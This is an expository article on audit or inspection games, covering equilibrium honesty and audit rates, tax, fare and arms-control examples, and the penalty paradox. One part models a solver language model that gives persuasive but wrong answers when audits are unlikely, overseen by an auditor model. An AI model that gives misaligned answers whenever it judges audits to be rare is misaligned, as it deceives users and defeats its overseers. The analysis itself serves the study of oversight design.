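# Audit games and the stability of honest behaviour under supervision

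## What is an audit game?

An audit game is a small mathematical model of supervision with two players. The agent can carry out a task or obligation honestly or cheat. The supervisor can pay for an audit, which reveals what the agent did, or save the money and trust the agent. Examples of the two players include a taxpayer and a revenue service, a passenger and a ticket inspector, a state that has signed a disarmament treaty and the agency that verifies it, and, in recent work, a language model that writes code and a second model that checks it. The older name is "inspection game". Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define it as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to a legal obligation, where that party may have an interest in violating it and chooses any violation strategically.

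*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives an example that shows why the word "strategically" matters. In July 1997 a newspaper reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that the ticket inspectors on the city's trains and buses collected only about half of what they cost in fines. If the city had kept a single inspector, many passengers would have travelled without a ticket, and the inspector's fines would have covered his cost several times over. With enough inspectors to check everybody, all passengers would have bought tickets, and a large, expensive staff would have collected nothing. How much inspection is worth paying for depends on how many people cheat, which in turn depends on how much inspection there is. Game theory is the standard tool for analysing this kind of circular dependence.

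### The payoffs

Five quantities describe the game. The gain, *g*, is what the agent gets from dishonesty, counted whether or not an audit follows. The penalty, *P*, is everything the agent loses when an audit catches its dishonesty, including any gain it has to hand back. The audit cost, *c*, is the supervisor's cost for one audit. The detection bonus, *b*, is the value to the supervisor of catching dishonesty, before subtracting *c*. It may be a bounty, a fine that the supervisor keeps, or harm that the audit averts. The empty-audit charge, *w*, is the supervisor's loss, in addition to *c*, when an audit finds nothing, such as a reprimand for harassing an honest taxpayer. A negative *w* is a subsidy for empty audits.

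In each cell below, the agent's payoff stands before the supervisor's.

| | Supervisor audits | Supervisor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 0, −*c* − *w* | 0, 0 |
| **Agent is dishonest** | *g* − *P*, *b* − *c* | *g*, 0 |

Now let the gain be 3, the penalty 10, the audit cost 1, the detection bonus 5 and the empty-audit charge 0:

| | Supervisor audits | Supervisor does not audit |
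|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent is dishonest** | −7, 4 | 3, 0 |

These are the payoffs of a tax evader who saves 3 but, if audited, must repay it and pay a fine of 7.

Undetected dishonesty usually harms the supervisor, but the bottom right cell sets the supervisor's payoff to zero by convention. A player's choice depends only on the difference in payoff between its two options, so adding the same amount to both of the supervisor's payoffs in the dishonest row does not change what either player does. The table can therefore be used to predict behaviour, but working out how well off the supervisor is requires including the harm in the payoffs.

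The basic version also assumes that the two players choose without seeing each other's choice, that they play only once, that both know the payoffs, and that audits are always accurate.

### Why somebody always wants to move

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the supervisor audits, the agent gets 0 from honesty and −7 from dishonesty, so its best response is honesty. If the supervisor does not audit, the agent gets 0 from honesty and 3 from dishonesty, so its best response is dishonesty. The supervisor's best response to a dishonest agent is to audit, which gives it 4 rather than 0. Its best response to an honest agent is not to audit, which gives it 0 rather than −1.

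A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can improve its payoff by changing its strategy alone. A pure strategy picks a single action with certainty. When each player has two actions, there are four pairs of pure strategies, one for each cell, so it is easy to check them all.

If the agent is honest and the supervisor does not audit, which is the outcome most people would want, the agent can gain 3 by cheating. Once the agent cheats, the supervisor can gain 4 by auditing. Once the supervisor audits, the agent can raise its payoff from −7 to 0 by returning to honesty. The supervisor can then gain 1 by no longer auditing, which leads back to the starting cell. In every cell exactly one player wants to move, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls games with this pattern discoordination games.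 The simplest is Matching Pennies, in which one child wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

### The equilibrium in probabilities

Letting players randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. The honesty rate *h* is the probability that the agent is honest, and the audit rate *a* is the probability that the supervisor audits.

If the supervisor audits at rate *a*, dishonesty brings the agent 3 − 10*a* on average, while honesty brings 0. The agent does better by cheating when the audit rate is below 0.3 and by being honest when it is above 0.3. The deterrence threshold is therefore 0.3, the gain of 3 divided by the penalty of 10. At exactly 0.3 the agent is indifferent, and only then can a mixture of honesty and dishonesty be a best response.

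The supervisor's calculation has the same form. An audit lowers the supervisor's payoff by 1 but adds 5 if the agent has cheated, which happens with probability 1 − *h*. The average gain from an audit is therefore 5(1 − *h*) − 1, which is zero when the honesty rate *h* is 0.8. When the agent is honest 80% of the time and the supervisor audits 30% of the time, each is playing a best response to the other. This mixed equilibrium is the game's only equilibrium.

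The supervisor's payoffs determined the agent's honesty rate, and the agent's payoffs determined the audit rate. This is a little strange at first, as Rasmusen remarks, and it leads to most of the surprising results about audit games.

In this equilibrium, the supervisor audits an honest agent in 24% of encounters and leaves an honest agent alone in 56%. It catches a dishonest agent in 6% and misses one in 14%. Both players earn 0 on average because the agent's occasional penalties cancel its gains, and the supervisor's detection bonuses cancel its losses from auditing.

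Avenhaus derives the same balance for the Munich tickets, where the fine is both the passenger's penalty and the inspector's bonus. At equilibrium a passenger pays the fare on average, whether or not he buys a ticket, and the fines exactly cover the cost of inspection. According to Avenhaus, the actual inspection rate in Munich was close to the predicted rate, which is the fare divided by the fine. The treasurer's complaint shows, however, that the fines did not match the cost of inspection. Avenhaus gives two reasons. Habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them, so the checks are not really random, and the inspectors took too little account of how widely passengers differ in how often, when and how long they travel.

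### Three things that "stable" can mean

To say that honesty is stable under supervision may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest form of stability is that no player gains by deviating, which is just the definition of a Nash equilibrium. If the agent's gain in the numerical table is set to 0 instead of 3, an honest agent and no audit form an equilibrium in pure strategies, because the agent gains nothing by cheating. But the agent loses nothing by cheating either, so it is honest only because it is indifferent and happens to choose honesty.

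A more demanding sense of stability requires that each player would lose by deviating, which game theorists call a strict equilibrium. The original table has no strict equilibrium, but changing one entry creates one. If the supervisor receives a subsidy of 2 for each audit that finds nothing (*w* = −2), auditing an honest agent brings it 1, while not auditing brings 0. When the agent is honest and the supervisor is certain to audit, the agent would lose 7 by cheating and the supervisor would lose 1 by not auditing. A mixed equilibrium can never be strict, because players mix only between actions with equal payoffs.

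Rasmusen notes that a small deviation that does not lower the deviating player's payoff destroys the equilibrium completely, because the other player responds to it. If the agent in the original game is honest 85% of the time instead of 80%, its own payoff does not change as long as the audit rate stays at 0.3. But the supervisor now loses a quarter of a unit on each audit, so it does best to stop auditing altogether. The agent then does best to cheat every time.

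In the third sense, an equilibrium is dynamically stable if players who adjust their behaviour step by step return to it after a small disturbance. In the audit game, the walk round the four cells showed that too much honesty leads to too little auditing, which leads to too little honesty, then to too much auditing, and then back to too much honesty. Whether this cycle dies out or continues forever depends on how the players adjust, which the payoff table does not specify. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language models in training and says that learning players are in general not drawn to its mixed equilibrium.

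An equilibrium can also be stable in any of these senses without being honest. If the audit cost rises from 1 to 6, above the detection bonus, the original table gains a strict equilibrium in which the agent always cheats and the supervisor never audits.

### What it means to be honest 80% of the time

Many people object to mixed strategies, with some reason, because few taxpayers decide at random whether to cheat on their returns. There are at least three ways to interpret the probabilities, and they fit different situations.

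Some players really do randomise. The American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, selects some of the returns that it audits at random, and Rasmusen adds the example of telephone companies that listen in on their operators at random to hear whether they are polite. For a supervisor this makes obvious sense, because an agent who can predict the audits will cheat between them. Nor does the model strictly need dice. It is enough that the action looks random to the other player, even if the one who takes it was never in doubt. (A revenue service that announces its audit rate beforehand, and is bound by the announcement, is playing a different game, because the agent then responds to a known rate.)

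The probabilities can also be read as shares of a population. Imagine a thousand taxpayers with the same payoffs, whom the supervisor cannot tell apart. If 800 are always honest and 200 always cheat, the supervisor faces the same odds as against one taxpayer who is honest 80% of the time, even though no taxpayer randomises. The totals are the same under both readings, but individual records differ. If taxpayers randomise, each has a mixed history, whereas in the divided population each is consistently honest or consistently dishonest. Testing the theory on real people therefore requires looking at both totals and individual records.

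Neither reading explains why indifferent players should choose in just the right proportions. John Harsanyi offered an answer in 1973, now known as purification. In reality no two players have quite the same payoffs, and each knows its own a little better than the other does. Suppose that the agent's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, instead of exactly 3, and that only the agent knows it. Suppose also that the audit cost is between 0.5 and 1.5 and that only the supervisor knows it. Neither player then needs to randomise. The agent cheats if its gain is above some cut-off, and the supervisor audits if its cost is below another.

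The cut-offs have to fit each other. The agent's must equal 10 times the audit rate, which is the penalty it expects, and the supervisor's must equal 5 times the rate of dishonesty, which is the bonus it expects. Solving the two conditions together gives a cut-off of about 3.65 for the gain and 0.87 for the audit cost. To an outsider the agent then looks honest about 83% of the time, and the supervisor seems to audit about 37% of the time. Shrink both ranges to a tenth of their width and the rates become 80.4% and 30.6%. As the private differences vanish, the rates approach 80% and 30%, the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Yet at every step before the limit almost every player has a definite best action and takes it. (Harsanyi's proof requires the private differences to be independent between the players.)

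Purification makes the mixed equilibrium a credible description of a state of rest, but it does not explain how players would reach that state or return to it after a disturbance.

### Where the model comes from

The first inspection games were about arms control. Avenhaus dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should distribute a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of items or events. For example, the inspector might check items from an assembly line to enforce a limit on military production, or earth tremors to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, since any tremor could be a hidden explosion.

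Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* recasts the problem as a game between an inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler may attempt one illegal act over several days, knows how many inspections the inspector has, and sees each one as it happens. The inspector gets 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the act succeeds, and something in between, such as one half, if the smuggler never acts. The smuggler loses whatever the inspector gets.

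With two days and one inspection, the problem can be written as a single payoff table for the first day. If the inspector inspects on the first day and the smuggler waits, the smuggler can act freely on the second day and the inspector ends with 0. If the inspector saves his inspection and the smuggler waits, the second day is covered and the inspector ends with a half. The players' best responses form the same cycle as in the audit game. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects on the first day with probability one third, and the smuggler acts that day with the same probability. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises this method by turning a long inspection problem into a chain of two-by-two games. Both players randomise at every stage as long as inspections and intended violations remain and there are fewer inspections than days.

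Unlike Dresher's inspector and violator, real supervisors and agents are seldom pure opponents. In the running example, the two players' payoffs add up to different totals in the four cells (−1, 0, −3 and 3), so one player's gain does not always equal the other's loss.

In an audit game, one player's loss is not simply the other's gain. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that the players' interests are wholly opposed and let the inspector announce his mixed strategy in advance. Arms control remained the main application for decades. Avenhaus and colleagues describe how the work moved from the test ban to accounting for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and after 1985 to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

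A separate line of thought began in economics with Becker (1968), who noted in *Crime and Punishment* that societies spend resources on preventing offences and apprehending offenders. His offender is rational and weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 10, the offender cheats whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises Becker's argument that, because both crime and fighting it are costly, some amount of crime minimises society's total loss, and the state can reach that amount by setting punishment and the probability of conviction at the right levels. The audit game keeps Becker's offender, but the probability of detection is set by a supervisor instead of the state. The supervisor has its own costs and rewards, and may stop looking once there is little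 to find.

The two lines of work together led to models of tax audits, insurance, accounting and environmental surveillance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys many of them. Rasmusen gives the tax model in its simplest form. Obeying the law costs a suspect 1, a caught cheat pays a fine, and preventing or catching cheating is worth 4 to the revenue service.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the game to language models. The agent is a solver, a model that answers a question or writes a program, and dishonesty means giving a misaligned answer, such as one that is persuasive but wrong. The supervisor is an auditor, which decides whether to send the answer on for a more thorough check. The solver receives a reward *r*_A unless an audit finds its answer misaligned, in which case it receives a lower reward *r*_M. A misaligned answer also brings the solver an extra benefit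 Ω, which represents the pull towards plausible wrong answers that ordinary training can produce. The penalty for dishonesty is therefore *r*_A − *r*_M, and the gain is Ω.

| Quantity | Symbol | Running value | Solver-auditor game | Tax game | Fare game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | *g* | 3 | Ω | 1, the cost of obeying | the fare |
| Penalty | *P* | 10 | *r*_A − *r*_M | the fine | the fine |
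| Audit cost | *c* | 1 | *r*_audit | cost of an audit | cost of a check |
| Detection bonus | *b* | 5 | *r*_catch | 4 | the fine |
| Empty-audit charge | *w* | 0 | *r*_fp | 0 | 0 |

The subscript in *r*_fp stands for "false positive", but in the basic model the auditor incurs this charge whenever it audits an aligned answer, even if the audit clears the solver, so it is an empty-audit charge in the sense used above. With the running values, the formulas of Agarwal and colleagues give an honesty rate of 0.8 and an audit rate of 0.3, as before.

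When the players are neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues define a model as having an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. The model need not reason about rewards. The payoff structure carries over from the cases of taxpayers and ticket inspectors, as does the question of where gradual adjustment will lead.

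## For which payoffs is honesty part of an equilibrium?

The argument for the mixed equilibrium used the numbers from the running example. Replacing those numbers with variables extends the argument to every game of this form, and the result depends only on the difference in payoff between each player's two actions.

### The two margins

At audit rate *a*, dishonesty brings the agent *g* − *aP* on average, while honesty brings it 0. The amount by which honesty beats dishonesty is the agent's margin for honesty:

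*aP* − *g*

A supervisor who does not audit gets 0. One who does audit meets an honest agent with probability *h* and loses *c* + *w*, or meets a dishonest agent with probability 1 − *h* and earns *b* − *c*. The average of the two is −*h*(*c* + *w*) + (1 − *h*)(*b* − *c*), which simplifies to the supervisor's margin for auditing:

*b* − *c* − *h*(*b* + *w*)

In the running example the margins are 10*a* − 3 and 4 − 5*h*. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same two expressions for their solver and auditor, and call them the deterrence margin and the audit margin.

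A player does best to be honest, or to audit, every time if its margin is positive and never if its margin is negative. It is willing to randomise only if its margin is zero. Each player's margin depends on the other player's rate and not on its own, so in an equilibrium each rate must be a best response to the other.

More auditing always makes honesty more attractive to the agent. More honesty usually makes auditing less attractive to the supervisor, because a larger share of audits find nothing, but this effect reverses if the subsidy for empty audits is large enough to make *b* + *w* negative.

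### The four pure outcomes

Setting each rate to 0 or 1 and checking whether both margins have the right sign is enough to test for a pure equilibrium. The last column gives the conditions Agarwal and colleagues list, in their notation.

| Outcome | Agent stays if | Supervisor stays if | Condition in Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, unaudited | *g* ≥ 0 | *b* ≤ *c* | *r*_catch ≤ *r*_audit |
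| Dishonest, audited | *g* ≥ *P* | *b* ≥ *c* | Ω ≥ *r*_A − *r*_M and *r*_catch ≥ *r*_audit |
| Honest, unaudited | *g* ≤ 0 | *c* + *w* ≥ 0 | Ω = 0 |
| Honest, audited | *g* ≤ *P* | *c* + *w* ≤ 0 | *r*_audit + *r*_fp ≤ 0 and Ω ≤ *r*_A − *r*_M |

The two versions differ in two ways. First, Agarwal and colleagues assume that the pull towards misaligned answers, Ω, is never negative, which makes the condition *g* ≥ 0 superfluous and turns *g* ≤ 0 into Ω = 0. Second, they leave out the supervisor's condition for the honest and unaudited outcome. That condition is needed because if the gain is 0 and an empty audit earns a subsidy of 2 at a cost of 1, the supervisor does better by auditing the honest agent than by not auditing it. The omission does not affect their main result, where they assume that an empty audit costs more than the subsidy it earns.

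### Why certain honesty is impossible when cheating pays and empty audits cost money

Suppose the gain *g* is positive and auditing an honest agent leaves the supervisor worse off overall, so *c* + *w* is also positive. Then no equilibrium exists in which the agent is certain to be honest.

1. Assume that such an equilibrium does exist, so that *h* = 1. The supervisor's margin is then *b* − *c* − (*b* + *w*), which equals −(*c* + *w*) and is negative.
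2. The supervisor's only best response is therefore never to audit, so *a* = 0.
3. The agent's margin is then 0 × *P* − *g*, which equals −*g* and is also negative. The agent does strictly better by cheating, which contradicts the assumption.

Certain honesty makes audits pointless, and without audits dishonesty pays.

The proof holds however large the penalty, the detection bonus or the harm from dishonesty. The penalty drops out in step 3 because it is multiplied by an audit rate of zero, and the detection bonus cancels in step 1. The harm does not matter because the supervisor cannot avert any by auditing someone who is honest.

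The proof depends on the rules of the basic game. The supervisor responds to the agent's honesty without committing to a strategy beforehand, and an audit never wrongly catches an honest agent. If the supervisor also collects the bonus on mistaken verdicts, auditing an honest agent can be worthwhile, and step 1 may fail.

The result rules out only an honesty rate of exactly 1, so a rate of 0.99 may still be possible. That rate is good enough for many purposes, probably including tax collection, but it may not be where one undetected violation could be catastrophic.

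### The two ways out

The proof assumes both *g* > 0 and *c* + *w* > 0, so its conclusion can fail in a one-shot game only if at least one of these conditions does not hold.

If the gain from cheating is zero or negative, because the agent gets nothing from it or dislikes it, the agent is honest without supervision. The supervisor then does not audit if audits that find no cheating cost money. This is the best outcome for everybody, but it removes the reason for having a supervisor. Avenhaus writes that without an incentive to violate, "the situation is pointless".

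Removing the temptation to cheat for only some agents may not reduce the total amount of cheating, because the others may cheat more often. Take a thousand taxpayers with the payoffs of the running example, and suppose that half of them would never cheat. The supervisor cannot tell who they are, so its decision depends only on the overall honesty rate, and it is still indifferent at 80%. The 500 tempted taxpayers therefore cheat 40% of the time, twice as often as before, and the total remains 200 cheats. If 900 of the thousand would never cheat, auditing is no longer worthwhile for the supervisor, and the remaining 100 cheat every time. In this model, removing the temptation for the first 800 taxpayers leaves the total unchanged, and removing it for each additional taxpayer reduces the total by one.

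The other way to make honesty part of an equilibrium is to ensure that the supervisor loses nothing when an audit finds no cheating, so that *c* + *w* is zero or negative. This happens when audits cost nothing and carry no charge, or when the supervisor receives a subsidy that covers the cost of each empty audit. The supervisor then has no reason to stop auditing an agent it knows to be honest. The penalty must still be at least as large as the gain from cheating, since otherwise the agent would cheat even when certain of being audited. It is a separate problem to design a subsidy that rewards empty audits without also rewarding the supervisor for not looking.

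Changing the rules of the game can also make honesty part of an equilibrium. Von Stengel shows that in his model of repeated inspections, if the inspector can commit to its mixed equilibrium strategy, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain.

### The mixed equilibrium

In the ordinary case, where neither exception applies, the penalty exceeds the gain and the bonus exceeds the audit cost, so none of the four pure outcomes is an equilibrium. Both players must then randomise, which requires both margins to be zero. Setting *aP* − *g* to zero gives the audit rate, and setting *b* − *c* − *h*(*b* + *w*) to zero gives the honesty rate. An asterisk marks the equilibrium values.

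*a** = *g* / *P*

*h** = (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *w*)

The running values give 0.3 and 0.8, as before. The rate of dishonesty, 1 − *h**, is often easier to think about. It equals (*c* + *w*)/(*b* + *w*), or *c*/*b* when there is no empty-audit charge, and at this rate the supervisor just breaks even on an audit. For example, without the charge, a supervisor who earns five times the cost of an audit from each catch needs one catch in five audits to break even.

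Other versions of the game give the same formulas once their payoffs are translated. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, write the crime rate as the inspection cost divided by the reward for a catch, and the inspection rate as the gain divided by the penalty. In Rasmusen's tax game, with an audit cost of *C* and a fine of *F*, suspects cheat with probability *C*/4 and the revenue service audits with probability 1/*F*. In the first example in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), *Inspection and crime prevention*, a violator gets 2 if not inspected and −1 if inspected. The inspector gets 1 for inspecting a violator, −2 for missing one and −1 for inspecting somebody who complies. The gain is 2 and the penalty is 3, the drop from 2 to −1, so the inspection rate is two thirds. An inspection raises the inspector's payoff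 by 3 if there is a violation and lowers it by 1 otherwise, so the individual complies three quarters of the time.

In Rasmusen's model, the revenue service's payoffs include the harm from cheating, so they show how much a supervisor loses in equilibrium. The service earns 4 − *C* on average, the same as it would earn by auditing every return. If the detection bonus of 5 in the running example stands for harm averted, the supervisor loses 0.7 per encounter to undetected cheating and spends 0.3 on audits. In this model, the total always equals the cost of one audit, which is 1 here. It would still be 1 if the harm were 50, because the agent would then cheat only 2% of the time.

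Rasmusen also points out that the formulas give an impossible probability when the game has no mixed equilibrium. If the detection bonus falls to 0.5 in the running example, *h** becomes −1. If the penalty falls to 2, *a** becomes 1.5. If the supervisor receives a subsidy of 2 for each empty audit, *h** becomes 4/3. In each case the true equilibrium is pure.

### The complete map

The agent has no temptation to be dishonest if *g* is negative, an audit can deter it if *g* is between 0 and *P*, and no audit can deter it if *g* is larger than *P*. The supervisor has four possibilities, because an audit that catches the agent may or may not cover its cost, and so may an audit that finds nothing. Combining the agent's three possibilities with the supervisor's four gives every case in which no two payoffs are exactly tied.

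| | No temptation (*g* < 0) | Audits can deter (0 < *g* < *P*) | Audits cannot deter (*g* > *P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only catches pay (*b* > *c*, *c* + *w* > 0) | Honest, unaudited | Mixed: *h** and *a** | Dishonest, audited |
| Every audit pays (*b* > *c*, *c* + *w* < 0) | Honest, audited | Honest, audited | Dishonest, audited |
| No audit pays (*b* < *c*, *c* + *w* > 0) | Honest, unaudited | Dishonest, unaudited | Dishonest, unaudited |
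| Only empty audits pay (*b* < *c*, *c* + *w* < 0) | Honest, audited | Honest, audited; dishonest, unaudited; or mixed | Dishonest, unaudited |

Eleven of the twelve cells have a single equilibrium. All the pure equilibria in the table are strict.

The running example is in the middle of the top row, the only cell where randomising is unavoidable. The literature concentrates on this cell, and researchers often assume the conditions that define it. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors, for instance, assume that inspecting a violator is worth the cost and that an inspected violator expects to lose by violating. Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that the reward exceeds the inspection cost and the penalty exceeds the gain. These assumptions are reasonable for many applications, but a designer of incentives should check them.

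The order of the payoffs determines which cell a game falls into. Within the mixed cell, the rates depend on the sizes of the payoffs, as Rasmusen notes for two-by-two games in general. The unit of measurement does not matter, so if the audit cost, the bonus and the charge all double, the honesty rate stays the same. Paying supervisors more for a catch does not raise the honesty rate if the audit cost rises in the same proportion.

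### Moving one payoff at a time

The map also shows the effect of changing one payoff while keeping the rest of the running example fixed. The level of honesty changes smoothly in some cases and jumps in others.

If the penalty is below 3, the agent cheats every time and the supervisor audits every time. With a penalty of 2, for example, the agent still has a net gain of 1 from cheating. Once the penalty passes 3, honesty jumps from 0% to 80% and stays there. The audit rate is 97% with a penalty of 3.1 and 1% with a penalty of 300. Above 3, a heavier penalty therefore reduces audits but does not increase honesty. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the central paradox of law enforcement, and it is the model's most disputed prediction.

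At a penalty of exactly 3, where the jump occurs, there is a continuum of equilibria. The supervisor audits every time, which leaves the agent indifferent between honesty and cheating, and any honesty rate from 0 to 0.8 keeps the supervisor auditing. Near this penalty the model is a poor guide to practice, because a principal who misjudges the agent's gain by a few per cent may get no honesty at all.

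The gain shows the same pattern in reverse. As it rises from just above 0 to just below 10, honesty stays at 0.8 and the audit rate climbs from almost 0 to almost 1. When the gain passes 10, honesty drops to 0. A supervisor who watched only the honesty rate, and not the audit rate, would have no warning that the temptation was growing.

At the boundary where the gain is exactly 0, the supervisor never audits, and any honesty rate from 0.8 to 1 is an equilibrium, including complete honesty. If the rate were lower, the supervisor would want to audit, and any chance of an audit would make an agent with nothing to gain strictly prefer honesty.

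**The detection bonus.** Larger bonuses raise honesty smoothly, with sharply diminishing returns.

| Detection bonus | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Audit rate | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Encounters that end in a catch | 0 to 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% | 0.3% |

Halving dishonesty requires doubling the bonus. Raising the bonus from 5 to 10 increases honesty by ten percentage points, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only nine more.

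Larger bonuses need not cost the principal more, though. With a bonus of 2, the supervisor makes a catch in 15% of encounters and earns 0.3 on average. With a bonus of 100, it makes a catch in only 0.3% of encounters and still earns 0.3. Because the rarer catches exactly offset the larger bonuses, the principal can in theory raise honesty to any level short of certainty for the same average outlay. This probably wouldn't work in practice, because with catches this rare a supervisor would need hundreds of audits to find out whether auditing is still profitable, and the calculation holds only if both players are already at the equilibrium.

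If the bonus is below the audit cost of 1, the supervisor never audits and the agent always cheats. If the bonus is exactly 1, the agent still always cheats, but the supervisor breaks even on each audit and may audit at any rate up to 0.3. Above that rate, the agent would become honest.

A lower audit cost also makes the agent more honest. With the bonus at 5, a cost of 4 gives an honesty rate of 0.2, a cost of 2.5 gives 0.5, and a cost of 0.5 gives 0.9. Unlike a larger bonus, a lower audit cost can bring the honesty rate to 1, because at a cost of 0 an audit that finds nothing no longer loses anything.

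Charging the supervisor for an empty audit, meaning an audit of an honest agent, makes the agent less honest. With a charge of 3 the honesty rate is 0.5, against 0.8 with no charge. A subsidy raises the honesty rate, to 0.89 at 0.5 per empty audit and 0.98 at 0.9. When the subsidy exactly covers the audit cost (*w* = −1), the agent is always honest, and the supervisor may audit at any rate from 0.3 to 1 because auditing an honest agent has a net payoff of zero.

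With any larger subsidy, such as the 2 per empty audit in the earlier example, the only equilibrium is the strict one in which the agent is always honest and the supervisor always audits. The audit rate jumps to 1 because the supervisor profits from every audit. A principal who wanted complete honesty with as few audits as possible would prefer the boundary, where the audit rate is 0.3. But the supervisor is indifferent there and has no incentive to keep to that rate, and if the rate falls below 0.3, the agent starts to cheat.

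### When one payment does two jobs

In practice, it is often impossible to change one payoff without changing another. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors consider an inspector who collects the fine and also bears the loss from undetected crime, which equals the criminal's profit. If inspections always catch a violator, a violator who is inspected loses both the fine and the profit, and the inspector is better off by the same amount, so the penalty and the detection bonus are always equal.

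With a criminal profit of 3, a fine of 7 and an inspection cost of 1, the profit and fine add up to 10, the honesty rate is 0.9 and the inspection rate is 0.3. Raising the fine to 17 raises the sum to 20 and the honesty rate to 0.95. A heavier fine makes people more honest here because it gives inspectors a stronger incentive to inspect. Whether penalties leave honesty unchanged therefore depends on who receives the fine.

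Wages can play the same double role. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes a game in which an employer pays a worker unless an inspection shows that the worker is shirking. A shirker who is caught loses the wage, and the employer saves it. In equilibrium, the probability of shirking is the cost of an inspection divided by the wage, and the probability of inspection is the worker's cost of effort divided by the wage. A higher wage therefore makes both shirking and inspection less likely.

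Raising the wage makes the worker shirk less, but beyond some point it lowers the employer's profit. Suppose an inspection costs 1, effort costs the worker 3, and a worker who works produces 100. The employer's average profit is highest at a wage of 10, where it is 80 and the worker works 90% of the time. Doubling the wage raises the work rate to 95% but lowers the profit to 75, because the employer pays the higher wage nearly every time and prevents only a little more shirking. Halving the wage to 5 also lowers the profit to 75.

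### Choosing the equilibrium

A principal who can set the penalty and the bonus separately can work backwards from the behaviour it wants. Suppose it wants an honesty rate of 0.95 and an audit rate of 0.1, and the gain is 3 and the audit cost is 1. The penalty must then be 3/0.1 = 30 and the bonus 1/0.05 = 20.

Agarwal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that adjusting the rewards can place the equilibrium at any pair of rates, including the extremes. If the gain is positive, no finite penalty brings the audit rate down to 0, so complete honesty with no audits cannot be reached, as the impossibility proof requires. Raising the penalty and the bonus only brings the equilibrium closer to that point. Agarwal and colleagues add that trained models may not be able to reach every pair of rates in any case.

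### A supervisor who earns money on clean reports

Only one cell of the map has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that the supervisor receives 2 for every audit that finds nothing but only 0.5 for a catch, with the audit cost still at 1 (*b* = 0.5, *w* = −2). Clean reports are now profitable, and catches lose money. With the agent's payoff first, the table becomes:

| | Supervisor audits | Supervisor does not audit |
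|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent is dishonest** | −7, −0.5 | 3, 0 |

These payoffs support two strict equilibria, one with complete honesty and one with complete dishonesty. When the agent is honest, the supervisor earns 1 by auditing, and because the supervisor audits, the agent would lose 7 by cheating. When the agent cheats, the supervisor would lose 0.5 by auditing, and because the supervisor does not audit, the agent would lose 3 by becoming honest.

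This happens because the supervisor's margin is now 1.5*h* − 0.5, which rises with honesty. The supervisor therefore has more reason to audit when the agent is more likely to be honest, the reverse of the usual relation. Rasmusen calls games with this structure coordination games. The players disagree about which outcome is better, since the agent gets 3 if they settle on dishonesty without audits and 0 if they settle on honesty with audits, while the supervisor gets 1 from the honest outcome and 0 from the dishonest one.

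There is also a mixed equilibrium, with an honesty rate of one third and an audit rate of 30%. These rates are better read as tipping points than as a forecast. A supervisor who believes the agent is honest more than a third of the time will audit, and an agent who expects an audit more than 30% of the time will be honest. If both beliefs are below these values, the supervisor does best not to audit and the agent does best to be dishonest, so each confirms the other's low expectations.

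The payoffs alone do not determine which of the two pure outcomes the players reach, though history, reputation, or what each side has heard about the other might. A principal can move the players out of the dishonest equilibrium by raising the detection bonus from 0.5 to just above 1. Auditing is then the supervisor's best choice whatever it believes about the agent, so honesty is the agent's only best response. Once the agent is honest, the supervisor catches no cheating, and the principal never has to pay the larger bonus. Raising the subsidy for clean reports instead would not move the players out of the dishonest equilibrium, because an agent who always cheats produces no clean reports.

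## Does a heavier penalty make the agent more honest?

Doubling the penalty in the running example from 10 to 20 halves the equilibrium audit rate, from 30% to 15%, but the agent is still dishonest 20% of the time. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that most people, and the economists who developed the theory of deterrence, were wrong to expect a heavier penalty to reduce cheating. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, stated the claim most bluntly. The dispute that followed was still going on when Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, applied his game to tax evasion.

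### Rain and police patrols

Tsebelis compares somebody without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. Each might estimate a probability, of rain or of a police patrol, and use it to calculate what to do. But the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people stay indoors, whereas the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many drivers speed, because the police would rather not patrol a road where everybody keeps to the limit. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

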